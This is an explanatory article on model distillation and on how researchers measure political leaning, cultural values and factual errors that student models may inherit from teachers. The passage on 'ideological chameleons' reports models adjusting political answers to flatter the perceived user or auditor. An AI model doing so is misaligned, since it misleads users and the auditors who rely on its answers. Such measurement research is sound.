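# What a language model inherits from the model whose answers it was trained on: political views, cultural outlook and factual errors

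## How one model is trained on another model's answers

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers build such a model in two phases. Pretraining fits it to a very large body of text and produces a base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B outputs George W. Bush's name and continues with text about an executive order, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

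Developers need many example answers to get a model from the first kind of behaviour to the second. People used to write these, but now another model usually does, and Lambert judges that strong models write better answers than most human writers can at that scale. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. The model that writes the answers is the teacher, and the model that trains on them is the student. Besides showing skill, the answers contain adjectives for a strike or a tax, assumptions about what a family looks like, and dates and figures, some of them wrong. It is not obvious whether the student picks up the teacher's outlook along with its skill, and how the training works gives reasons to expect either outcome.

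### From prompts to a trained student

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a convenient case to follow because its makers published the recipe in detail. *Olmo 3* (2025) sets out how they built the Think version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers:

1. They collected prompts: mathematics and programming problems, requests with precise formatting constraints, real conversations between users and chatbots, and prompts that test whether a model refuses harmful requests.
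2. They had teachers answer. QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote the answers to most of the mathematics, programming and formatting prompts, sometimes up to 16 answers per prompt. DeepSeek R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took the chat, safety and multilingual prompts.
3. They filtered. Out went unfinished or repetitive answers, code that failed its tests, mentions of other developers, and reasoning with too many Chinese characters or with "Chinese political values". They also removed prompts that overlapped with the tests they would later use.
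4. They fine-tuned the base model on what was left, about 2.27 million examples for the smaller of two sizes, going through the data twice. The final version of this stage is a weighted merge of two training runs.

In step 2, R1 answered all the chat and safety prompts, which are the most likely to draw out an opinion. They account for about 180,000 examples, or 8% of the total. R1 is therefore the first place to look for the source of a political view in Olmo 3 Think, even though QwQ wrote most of the data.

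The filter for political values suggests that Ai2's researchers expected the answers to pass on some political views. But such a filter checks only what a text contains, so it can miss an answer that leaves out an event without saying so. This is a problem with R1 because DeepSeek's models are censored.

Olmo 3 also has an Instruct version, which answers without the long reasoning. Ai2 started with the Think model as it stood after step 4, then fine-tuned it on a different mixture in which answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 replaced those of older OpenAI models. So even a model whose training is fully disclosed can have several teachers.

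### What the training objective rewards

Step 4 is supervised fine-tuning, and its objective fits on one line. Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024), in *LLM See, LLM Do*, write it as

$$\arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\hat y)\sim \hat D}\big[\log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x)\big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $\hat y$ the teacher's answer to it, $\hat D$ the collection of such pairs, and $\theta$ the student's adjustable numbers. In words: adjust the student until the teacher's answers are as probable as possible, on average over the collected prompts. The log-probability of a whole answer is a sum over its tokens,

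$$\log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p_\theta(\hat y_t \mid x, \hat y_{<t}),$$

so the training scores the student one token at a time, each time with the teacher's preceding words in place. The loss is this sum with its sign reversed. A token to which the student already gives 95% adds 0.05 to the loss; a token to which it gives 2% adds 3.9. The pressure falls where the two models differ.

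A student model might inherit its teacher's views because training pushes it towards the teacher's choice of words. If the teacher calls a policy "reckless" where the student would have called it "bold", training makes the student more likely to write "reckless". But training pushes the student towards the teacher's headings, polite openings and punctuation in the same way, so in an answer of 400 tokens that one adjective is a small part of the training signal.

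The objective has no term for truth, fairness or balance, and no examples of answers to avoid. The student gets the same credit for reproducing a wrong date from the teacher's answer as for reproducing a right one. Shimabucoro and colleagues note that teachers are supposed to be better than their students, but the objective does not account for how that superiority shows up in the data or what else comes with it.

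Training on a teacher's answers constrains the student only on the prompts in the collection. Its behaviour on other prompts depends on how it generalises, which no formula can predict. Shimabucoro and colleagues had two models, Llama 2 7B and Mixtral-8x7B, answer the same 52,000 everyday prompts, and trained three students on each set of answers. Some students' answers more than doubled in length. Scores for social stereotyping also changed, but not consistently towards the teacher's. In some cases a student's score fell although its teacher's was higher. Close imitation on the training prompts therefore does not guarantee that a student will resemble its teacher on traits those prompts do not involve.

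### Written answers and full probabilities

Distillation originally meant training a student model on a teacher model's probabilities, not just its text. At each position in a text, the teacher computes a probability for every possible next token, and the student can train on all of them. *What Is AI Model Distillation?* (Wright, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that assigns a picture an 85% chance of being a motorcycle, 12% an e-bike and 2.7% a donkey. The label "motorcycle" alone would leave out the information that an e-bike is a much closer match than a donkey.

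For a language model, in Lambert's account, the loss becomes

$$-\sum_t \sum_k q(k \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log p_\theta(k \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

with $q$ for the teacher's probabilities and $k$ running over every token in the vocabulary. Making this small is equivalent to bringing the student's distribution as close as possible to the teacher's. Training on written answers is the special case in which $q$ is 1 for the token the teacher actually wrote and 0 for all the rest.

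The difference can affect how one-sided a student's political answers are. Suppose a teacher answers "yes" to a question about taxes 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. With full probabilities, each example pulls the student towards 70/30. With written answers, each example pulls it entirely towards "yes" or entirely towards "no", and only many sampled answers average out to 70/30. If the developer always keeps the teacher's most probable answer, the student is trained only on "yes" and can become more one-sided than the teacher. Lambert describes a similar choice by Kim and Rush, who brought distillation to whole sequences of text in 2016. They could not sum over every possible answer, so they trained on a single high-probability one.

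Outsiders who reach a teacher through a paid interface can usually train a student only on its written answers. Proprietary services rarely expose the teacher's full probabilities, and training on those probabilities often requires teacher and student to split text into the same tokens. Companies that own their teacher have more options. In a newer variant of distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher's probabilities are used to grade each token. Lambert lists Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the models trained with new forms of this method.

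### The extent of the practice, and the dispute of 2026

Stanford's Alpaca, released in 2023, was one of the first datasets of model-written answers. It has 52,000 examples, and Shimabucoro and colleagues reused its prompts. Lambert estimates that it contains about 10 million tokens of training text. Tülu 3, an open collection from Ai2, is about fifty times larger, and OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 collection of worked reasoning, has about 10 billion tokens. Lambert concludes that model-written answers have largely replaced human ones in supervised fine-tuning, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems.

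Much of this training is routine. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the US Senate that Google distils its fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and that academics commonly distil commercial models for research. The practice is contentious when one company trains on a competitor's answers. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) presents the findings of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and compiled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

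On September 8, 2026, three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling US AI models on an industrial scale. MeriTalk reported that the alleged activity involved billions of tokens over millions of interactions with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024. The agencies called the technique itself "legitimate and useful", according to *What is AI distillation?* (Kobie, 2026). None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said the practice was common among US companies too. Distillation is not illegal, but OpenAI's terms of use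 restrict using its output to build competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's do the same unless the company gives permission.

Sources disagree about how much the accused companies' models gained from training on American models' answers. One US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers had complained in July, before the advisory, of a lack of evidence for such claims about Kimi K3. This uncertainty makes the models harder to judge. Ai2 lists the teacher models for Olmo 3, but Kimi's are only alleged, and even a proven allegation would not show which prompts the American models answered or what share of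 the training data they wrote.

The agencies advise providers to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, without telling the user, which could make the problem worse. A student trained on the altered answers may pick up errors that its teacher does not make for ordinary customers, and ordinary tests of the teacher would not reveal them.

### What a worldview is, and where a view can come from

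Applied to a model, the word worldview is loose unless it refers to things someone can measure. Three will do:

- Political leaning is a consistent tilt of the model's answers towards one side of political questions. One lopsided answer is not enough.
- Cultural values are the positions its answers take on matters such as family, religion and authority, where people in different countries differ. The natural measurement is a distance: whose answers do the model's most resemble?
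- Beliefs about facts are the claims its answers treat as true, and how confidently. "Belief" is shorthand for a stable pattern in the output and implies nothing about an inner life.

Of political views, cultural outlook and factual errors, only factual errors can be checked against a right answer, so a student model can inherit an error in a stricter sense than it can inherit a leaning. There is also no reason to expect a student to inherit all three together. It might pick up its teacher's mistakes about medieval history but none of its political views.

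A student model may agree with its teacher even if the teacher's answers didn't cause the agreement. The student may have learned the view from its pretraining text, which probably overlaps heavily with the teacher's because both will have drawn heavily on the public web. The view may also come from the teacher's answers, in which case it depends partly on the prompts the developer chose, since a teacher asked for a geometry proof won't express a view on immigration.

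A model can also pick up another model's outlook during preference training, which usually comes next. This training rewards answers that people or a scoring model prefer, and the preferences often come from a model too. For Olmo 3 Think, Ai2 paired answers from Qwen3 32B, as the better ones, with answers from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, as the worse ones. Qwen3 32B also graded open-ended chat in the last stage of training. Either step could introduce an outlook that did not come from R1. Lambert's rule of thumb is that preference data from models is low in noise and high in bias, so any slant it has will be systematic.

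Finally, the wording of the question can itself produce a view. A model told to choose between "agree" and "disagree" may take a position even though it would have set out both sides if allowed to write freely.

Separating these sources requires experiments that change one and hold the others fixed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran one in 2026 on non-political traits, training the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 of the Olmo prompts and varying which model wrote the answers. The student kept a tendency to express doubt that the year was 2026 when another Gemini model had written the answers, but largely lost it when trained on Olmo's original answers. Its displays of negative emotion under repeated criticism dropped with the switch to Olmo's prompts, with little difference between teachers.

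## Measuring the teacher's political leaning

To find out whether a student has picked up its teacher's politics, a developer first has to measure the teacher's. The quick way is to give the model a political questionnaire written for people and make it choose from the listed answers. The slower way is to have it write something, such as an essay or policy advice, and score the text for slant. The two methods can give quite different results for the same model, and researchers still disagree about which to believe.

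### Questionnaires

Many studies use the Political Compass Test. It has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives an economic score (left to right) and a social score (libertarian to authoritarian), each running from −10 to 10. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a consistent basis for comparing many models, but accepts that its fixed answers lose much of what a model would write in free text.

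Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave this test and ten others to 24 chat models, ten times each. The models are now obsolete, but researchers still dispute the design in later studies. Rozado asked each question separately, placing it between randomly chosen phrases that pushed the model to pick a listed answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo then matched the reply to one of the options. If none fitted, Rozado asked the model again, up to ten times. GPT-4's replies were invalid about a third of the time, mostly because it responded that it had no political preferences.

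On the Political Compass, the models' mean scores were left of centre on the economic axis (−3.69) and libertarian on the social axis (−4.19). Most of the other tests also placed the models on the left. The Nolan Test was an exception and classified most of the same models as centrist, so a developer who used only that test would have reported a neutral teacher. Rozado could not explain why its results differed.

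Rozado also tested five base models, from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, and they scored close to the centre. This is weak evidence that the leaning comes from post-training, because about 42% of the base models' replies were invalid. Even when GPT-3.5 Turbo assigned an answer to a reply, its choice matched Rozado's own reading only 56% of the time. Random answers also produce a score near the centre, and so does a mixture of strong left-wing and strong right-wing views. Rozado called the result inconclusive. A developer who starts from a base model therefore can't use a questionnaire to reliably measure its leaning before further training.

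The chat models' scores were very similar across companies. Rozado wondered whether other developers had spread ChatGPT's leaning by training on its answers, but doubted that this could explain every model.

### The dispute over forced choices

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) objected that such tests force a model to take sides when it otherwise might not. They gave ten models the Political Compass propositions and the four possible answers, but did not tell them to choose one. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer. Even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the propositions. The researchers read 100 of the invalid replies and found that 63 argued both sides, which the test cannot record.

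They then forced a choice of answer and varied the wording. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" each proposition, moved its scores from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). Such small changes moved scores by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own 2020 chart.

Finally, they had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B respond to the same propositions in free text, for example as a blog post, while still asking for a clear stance. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing in multiple choice to mostly disagreeing in free text on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition. About two thirds of the changes on economic questions were from a left-leaning answer to a right-leaning one.

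That one-way pattern suggests a cause other than ideology. Models may choose "agree" too readily on agreement scales, which *Framing the Narrative* (2026) lists as a possible artefact of multiple-choice tests. If more of a test's statements express left-wing positions than right-wing ones, a model with this bias will look left-wing.

Rozado replied that the models kept leaning the same way when retested. Across the ten retakes, a model's score on a test typically varied by only 8% (the median ratio of standard deviation to mean). But this figure doesn't really address the objection about wording, because Rozado drew new surrounding phrases for every question, so the effects of wording largely averaged out within each run. Röttger and colleagues kept one wording for a whole run, so its effect could accumulate. Their two models still stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under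 all ten wordings, which supports Rozado on the general direction. The exact coordinates and the answer to any single question are much less dependable.

Rozado conceded that the complaint about forced answers was more valid. It is also the more important complaint for distillation, because a student usually trains on the teacher's essays and explanations. A stable questionnaire score is of little use if it doesn't predict what the teacher writes in them.

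The lack of a neutral option can also affect the result. *Revisiting the political biases of ChatGPT* (Fujimoto and Takemoto, 2023) found an early GPT-3.5 almost neutral on the Political Coordinates Test, which allows "neither agree nor disagree", but clearly left-libertarian on the Political Compass, which does not. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) suggests that the left lean in earlier studies may be an artefact of the test format. When given unfinished sentences to complete, the model it tested mostly produced balanced lists of perspectives.

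### Scoring what a model writes

The leaning persisted in the two largest tests of free text here, which suggests that the format doesn't fully explain it.

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, combined three orientation tests with three measures of free text. The first text measure compared the models' policy advice and commentary with phrases that either Democrats or Republicans favour in the US Congress. For the second, GPT-4o mini labelled the policy advice as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. For the third, it rated how positively the models wrote about 290 public figures. The chat models scored left of centre on all three text measures. The base models did too, but only mildly, and the orientation tests again placed them near the centre.

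All of these measures are imperfect. Rozado checked the phrase count on a million news articles, where it correlated at 0.80 with ratings of the outlets' bias. But phrases that Democrats favour, such as "gun violence", may simply be more common in everyday English. If GPT-4o mini has a political leaning, that could affect what it labels as centrist.

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, stayed closer to what people actually ask for. From real conversations they took 3,916 writing requests, with the subject removed, and 212 political issues. With three framings of each issue (neutral, positive and negative), this gives 2.49 million prompts. They used a subset of 636,000 on eight models and had Llama 3.1 70B grade each text from "only pro" to "only con". The score for an issue is

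$$s = \frac{n_{\text{pro}} - n_{\text{con}}}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of answers. It runs from −1 to 1, and the same formula works for voters, which makes the two comparable.

Every model had a majority stance on at least 70% of the issues when the prompt was neutral. Sometimes that stance was neutral, as for the ethics of abortion. But GPT-4o mini consistently took one side on 111 of the 212 issues, and not only on subjects such as domestic violence, where most people would want it to. On 17 of the 20 issues with survey data from US voters, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. Even then, they did not always agree with Democrats, who were almost evenly split on the death penalty (−0.04), while the models wrote against it fairly consistently (about −0.5).

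These results and those of *The Neutral Mask* may both be right, since a model has more room to argue a case when writing an essay than when finishing a sentence. But the prompt format can't explain all of the lean.

IssueBench also found that the eight models expressed nearly identical views, which makes inheritance hard to study. The clearest exceptions were two questions about Chinese politics, on which Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B was more neutral or positive than the rest. The informative issues are therefore the few on which teacher and student differ before training.

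### The developers' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic now test their own models, but neither company's main score gives the direction of a leaning.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, o3's worst score was 0.138 and GPT-4o's was 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.

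OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use show signs of political bias. The share is low partly because most people ask about things other than politics. A training set with many political prompts could contain a much larger share of biased answers.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests for the same kind of help from opposite political sides, such as an essay for each party's health policy. A grader checks whether both responses have equal depth, engagement and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic's *election safeguards update* reports similar scores for newer Claude models, with 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

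Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of the pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. The two models' grades differed most for Llama 4, so its low score depends partly on the choice of grader. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite but didn't do what the user had asked.

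Anthropic tested its models with the system prompt from Claude.ai. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and this one includes instructions on political neutrality. A developer who calls Claude directly doesn't get those instructions by default. Anthropic found that system prompts can appreciably change the result, so its measurements may not hold for a Claude teacher run with a different system prompt or none.

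### Votes and referenda in 2026

A model that helps both sides equally may still strongly prefer one when it has to choose. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report on a test by the research studio Convovo. Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races and told them to name one candidate in each. Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%.

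OpenAI objected that the test used the developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Developers usually collect a teacher's answers through that interface, so the objection matters little for distillation. The forced choice is a better reason for caution, because it can turn a slight preference into a near-unanimous one. The models also searched the web, so their picks partly depend on what they found. Still, the test suggests that the choice of teacher can matter, even though the models in IssueBench behaved almost identically.

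Asking for concrete decisions can also make models look more centrist. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss politicians fill in before elections. All 66 scored to the left of the average member of parliament, and a model's country of origin made no detectable difference. The study then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 real referenda and asked for a yes or no on each. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time in the main condition, which left eight models to compare.

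On the questionnaire, these eight models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte, but on the referenda they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted, although eight models are too few to rule out a link. GPT-5.4 may also have known some of the referendum results, since the prompts gave the title and date of each vote and its answers matched the actual outcome 97.9% of the time.

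Grok 4.20 voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and rejected progressive and conservative ones at almost the same rate. A student model could inherit this tendency to vote against change, and a test that measures only left-right leaning would probably miss it.

Language affected some models' votes more than others'. GPT-5.4 gave the same vote in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98% of the referenda, while Mistral's model did so on only 50%.

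### A leaning that depends on who is asking

Two studies from May 2026 suggest that a model's political leaning depends at least partly on who is asking, which none of the scores so far reflect.

Soares, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, wrote 56 pairs of opposing statements about Brazilian politics with the help of language models. They asked 21 models, in Portuguese, how far they agreed with each statement, from −2 to 2. In effect, a model's position is

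$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(r_i - l_i),$$

where $r_i$ and $l_i$ are its answers to the right-wing and left-wing statements in pair $i$. The score runs from −4 to 4, and a model that agrees with everything gets 0, which removes much of the problem with agreeable models.

When given no information about the user, 20 of the 21 models scored left of zero. When the system prompt described the user as right-wing, all 21 moved right and most crossed zero. Describing the user as left-wing moved them left. These shifts were often larger than the differences between models. The shifts were largest on the economy and security, and smallest on corruption and democratic institutions.

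Llama 3.1 8B's answers were among the steadiest, but it agreed with more than 90% of the statements whoever the user was, so the steadiness may only reflect a tendency to agree. The researchers also warn against drawing strong conclusions from the starting scores, because the right-wing statements may have been harder to agree with.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found the same thing with American survey questions. Six models gave answers closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of the 500 most partisan questions. Adding one sentence that introduced the asker as a conservative Republican cut this share to 14–43%, while introducing the asker as a progressive Democrat raised it to 85–93%.

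When the models were asked to describe the person behind an unmarked question, they named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, they picked 75% of the time the one that Democrats prefer. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that part of the measured lean comes from models adjusting their answers to an imagined academic. This is plausible, but as they acknowledge, the reasons a model gives may not be what drives its answers.

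ChatGPT does seem to have a left-leaning default that sometimes overrides an assigned opinion. Piao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, assigned political opinions to ChatGPT agents and let agents with the same opinion talk in pairs. Right-leaning agents occasionally switched to the left after one exchange, but left-leaning agents never switched to the right.

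So a teacher's leaning is better described as a default position plus a tendency to shift towards the user's views. The default matters most when the training prompts reveal nothing about who wrote them. When the prompts come from real users whose politics are obvious, the teacher's answers may lean both ways, and the student could learn to follow the user instead of learning a position.

### A protocol for profiling a teacher

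A developer can measure both parts before collecting any training data:

1. **Settings.** Use the interface, system prompt and reasoning mode that will produce the training answers. Run everything on the starting model too, because only a difference between the two leaves something to inherit.
2. **Question types.** Combine opposing statements, writing requests and concrete policy decisions, and report their scores separately. Take the writing requests from the prompts intended for training. Have graders from two companies score the texts, and read a sample by hand.
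3. **Languages.** Test every language in which the student will train or work. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which covers eight open models in 14 languages, found that the language alone can move a model's score.
4. **Paraphrases.** Ask each question in about ten wordings, and report the spread as well as the average. A difference between teacher and starting model that is smaller than the spread is not worth acting on.
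5. **Repeated samples.** Leave the model's random variation switched on and ask several times. If a model takes one side with probability $p$, the standard error after $n$ independent answers is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For an even split, 20 answers leave a margin of about 22 percentage points either way, and 100 leave about 10.
6. **The asker.** Repeat a subset with no information about the user, with a left-wing user and with a right-wing user. Record how far the answers move.
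7. **Refusals.** Count them by topic and by side, and don't force an answer or fill in a neutral one. As *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) points out, a questionnaire records a forced pick as a preference even if the model would have declined to answer a real user. If the refusals stay in the training data, the student will learn them as well.

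## Measuring cultural outlook in teachers and in models built for other countries

Political questionnaires usually place a model among the parties of one country. They can't show whether a model built for Hindi or Arabic speakers has an American outlook on family, religion or authority. To measure that, researchers give the model questions from international surveys, which people in about a hundred countries have answered, and look for the countries whose answers are closest to the model's.

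### How the cultural map works

The best-known tool is the Inglehart-Welzel map, which turns the answers to ten survey questions into two numbers. The questions cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, homosexuality, abortion, national priorities, and the qualities children should learn at home. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of diversity and support for gender equality. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values.

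Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, rebuilt the map from 393,536 survey responses and then placed five OpenAI models on it. The calculation has four steps:

1. Standardise the answers. For each question $j$, subtract the average answer of all respondents and divide by the standard deviation, which gives $z_j$.
2. Find the axes. Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sums of the ten answers that capture the most variation between people. With weights $w_{j1}$ and $w_{j2}$ for the two axes, a respondent's position is

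$$x = 1.81\sum_j w_{j1} z_j + 0.38, \qquad y = 1.61\sum_j w_{j2} z_j - 0.01.$$

3. Average the positions of a country's respondents. This worked for 107 countries and territories.
4. Put the same ten questions to the model, and apply the same averages, standard deviations and weights to its answers.

The cultural distance between model $m$ and country $c$ is then the ordinary straight-line distance:

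$$d(m,c) = \sqrt{(x_m - x_c)^2 + (y_m - y_c)^2}.$$

The two axes capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers, so a teacher and its student can score the same on both and still give different answers on abortion, for example.

### Where the GPT models landed

Tao and colleagues told the models to answer as "an average human being", and for all but GPT-3 they averaged the results over ten versions of that phrase. All five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, scored towards the self-expression end, near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was closest to Finland (a distance of 0.20) and furthest from Jordan (4.10). The models varied more on the other axis, with no trend over time.

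The researchers then told the models to answer as someone born and living in a particular country. This cut GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57, but the effect varied widely by country. Its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, while its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. Naming the country improved the match for 71% of countries and territories, and made no difference or worsened it for the rest.

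A developer could use the same trick when collecting a teacher's answers, but Tao and colleagues warn against assuming that it works as well on the essays and advice that a student trains on.

They suggest three possible causes of the Western lean: the English prompts, the mix of text the models trained on, and the values of a development team based in the US. Their experiment can't separate these.

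### How much of this is noise

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with twelve models, including four from Chinese developers and one built for Arabic speakers. They put each question in 30 wordings, ten each in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone. They also ran one wording ten times to see how much the answers varied by chance. For each model $m$ and question $q$ they computed a noise-to-signal ratio:

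$$\mathrm{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q) + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}.$$

The numerator is the model's variation between repeated runs plus its variation between wordings. The denominator is the spread of the models' average answers to that question. If the ratio is above 1, a single answer can't reliably distinguish the model from the others. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 usable combinations of model and question (42%).

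Changing the tone alone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units, which is about GPT-4o's average distance from a country in the earlier study. Qwen2.5-3B moved by only 0.11 units. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, from the same company, were about 3 units apart.

All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place were on the self-expression side of the map, including the four Chinese ones. They attribute this more to the survey, which asked ten questions in English, than to the training data. That goes further than their evidence, because the Chinese models also trained on a great deal of English text, and without a test in Chinese or Arabic nobody can tell which explanation is right. Nguyen and Ahmad leave open whether the models would still lean toward self-expression in other languages or with other questions.

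The noise-to-signal ratio is also a poor test of the Western lean, because its denominator measures only how much the models differ from one another. If twelve models give nearly the same answer, the denominator is small and the ratio can be high, even when the shared answer is far from the typical answer in Jordan.

The general direction still holds despite the criticism, but claims such as "GPT-4o is closest to Finland" and small differences between models are unreliable. A developer who wants to know whether a student has moved towards its teacher should therefore compare their answers question by question before looking at the map.

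### Tests that don't use the ten questions

*Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), a study in Arabic, gives some evidence that the lean doesn't come only from asking questions in English. Native Arabic speakers rated six models' answers to culturally sensitive prompts in Arabic. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1, averaged 3.84, and the best Arabic-focused one, Fanar 2.0, averaged 3.83. But the raters marked the two kinds of model down for almost completely different reasons. They criticised general-purpose models for a secular or "both-sides" treatment of matters they considered settled, and almost never for factual errors. They criticised Arabic-focused models for errors about scripture, and rarely for their framing.

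A developer who trained an Arabic model on a general-purpose teacher's answers might therefore correct the model's mistakes about scripture but also make its outlook more secular. An overall rating could fail to show that trade-off.

Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, found a different problem in free text. They took 80 film plots, 20 each from China, India, Iran and the United States, and had people from those countries write down the social norms in each plot. GPT-4o did the same. Other people from the same countries rated the model's norms as less specific to the culture than the human ones but about as accurate, except for a small gap on the Chinese films. Adding the country to the prompt made no significant difference, perhaps because the plots already revealed it. A student model trained on such answers could learn norms that are correct almost everywhere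 but not the ones particular to the place it was built for.

Kim and Baek (2024), in *Exploring Large Language Models on Cross-Cultural Values in Connection with Training Methodology*, used 209 questions from the World Values Survey and named a country in every prompt. This measures how well a model predicts people's answers, not whether it shares their outlook. Most models were better at predicting answers from Western countries. The Yi models, trained on large amounts of both English and Chinese text, did markedly better than the others on non-Western countries. But on Nguyen and Ahmad's map, which was based on prompts that named no country, Yi-6B still landed on the self-expression side.

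Kim and Baek also found that Phi-3, a small Microsoft model trained partly on model-written text, did better than the larger Llama 3 8B. They suggest that bigger models had passed on their cultural knowledge to Phi-3. This is a guess, because they only assumed that bigger models wrote the text, and the two models differ in many other ways.

### Six models built for India

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models built for a country share its outlook. It compared six Indic models, trained on Indian languages for Indian users, with six global models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral.

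When the prompt didn't mention India, every Indic model was farther from India on the cultural map than the average American was. Asking in Hindi moved the Indic models about 18% closer to India, but mainly because it moved them towards the United States, which lies in the same direction. The map's noise problems apply here too, although the researchers collected 100 answers to each question.

Their second test doesn't depend on the map. They took 94 survey questions on which Indians and Americans differ, and compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers with the shares of people who chose them:

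$$\mathrm{CAD} = \mathrm{Sim}(m,\text{India}) - \mathrm{Sim}(m,\text{US}).$$

$\mathrm{Sim}$ is 1 when two distributions are identical and falls as they diverge, so a negative result means the model is closer to American opinion. All the global models that could be tested this way leaned towards American opinion, as did three of the Indic models (Sarvam-M, Krutrim-2 and Nanda). The other three Indic models were close to neutral.

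A model can be closer to American opinion without answering like a typical American. Sarvam-M was more one-sided than either the Indian or the American public on whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. It gave a probability of 98% to "very bad", an answer that 63% of Americans and 17% of Indians chose. Among Indians, 53% said military rule would be somewhat or very good, compared with 17% of Americans.

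The Indic models also did worse on questions about Indian customs than on questions about American ones, and training for India rarely helped. Airavata answered 52% of the questions about Indian culture correctly, compared with 57% for the assistant version of Llama 2 7B, the model it derives from. On Indian etiquette, Sarvam-M scored 35% and its Mistral counterpart scored 61%. In one question, a guest passes the salt with only her left hand, which many Indians would find disrespectful. The Mistral model correctly answered that this was unacceptable, but Sarvam-M did not.

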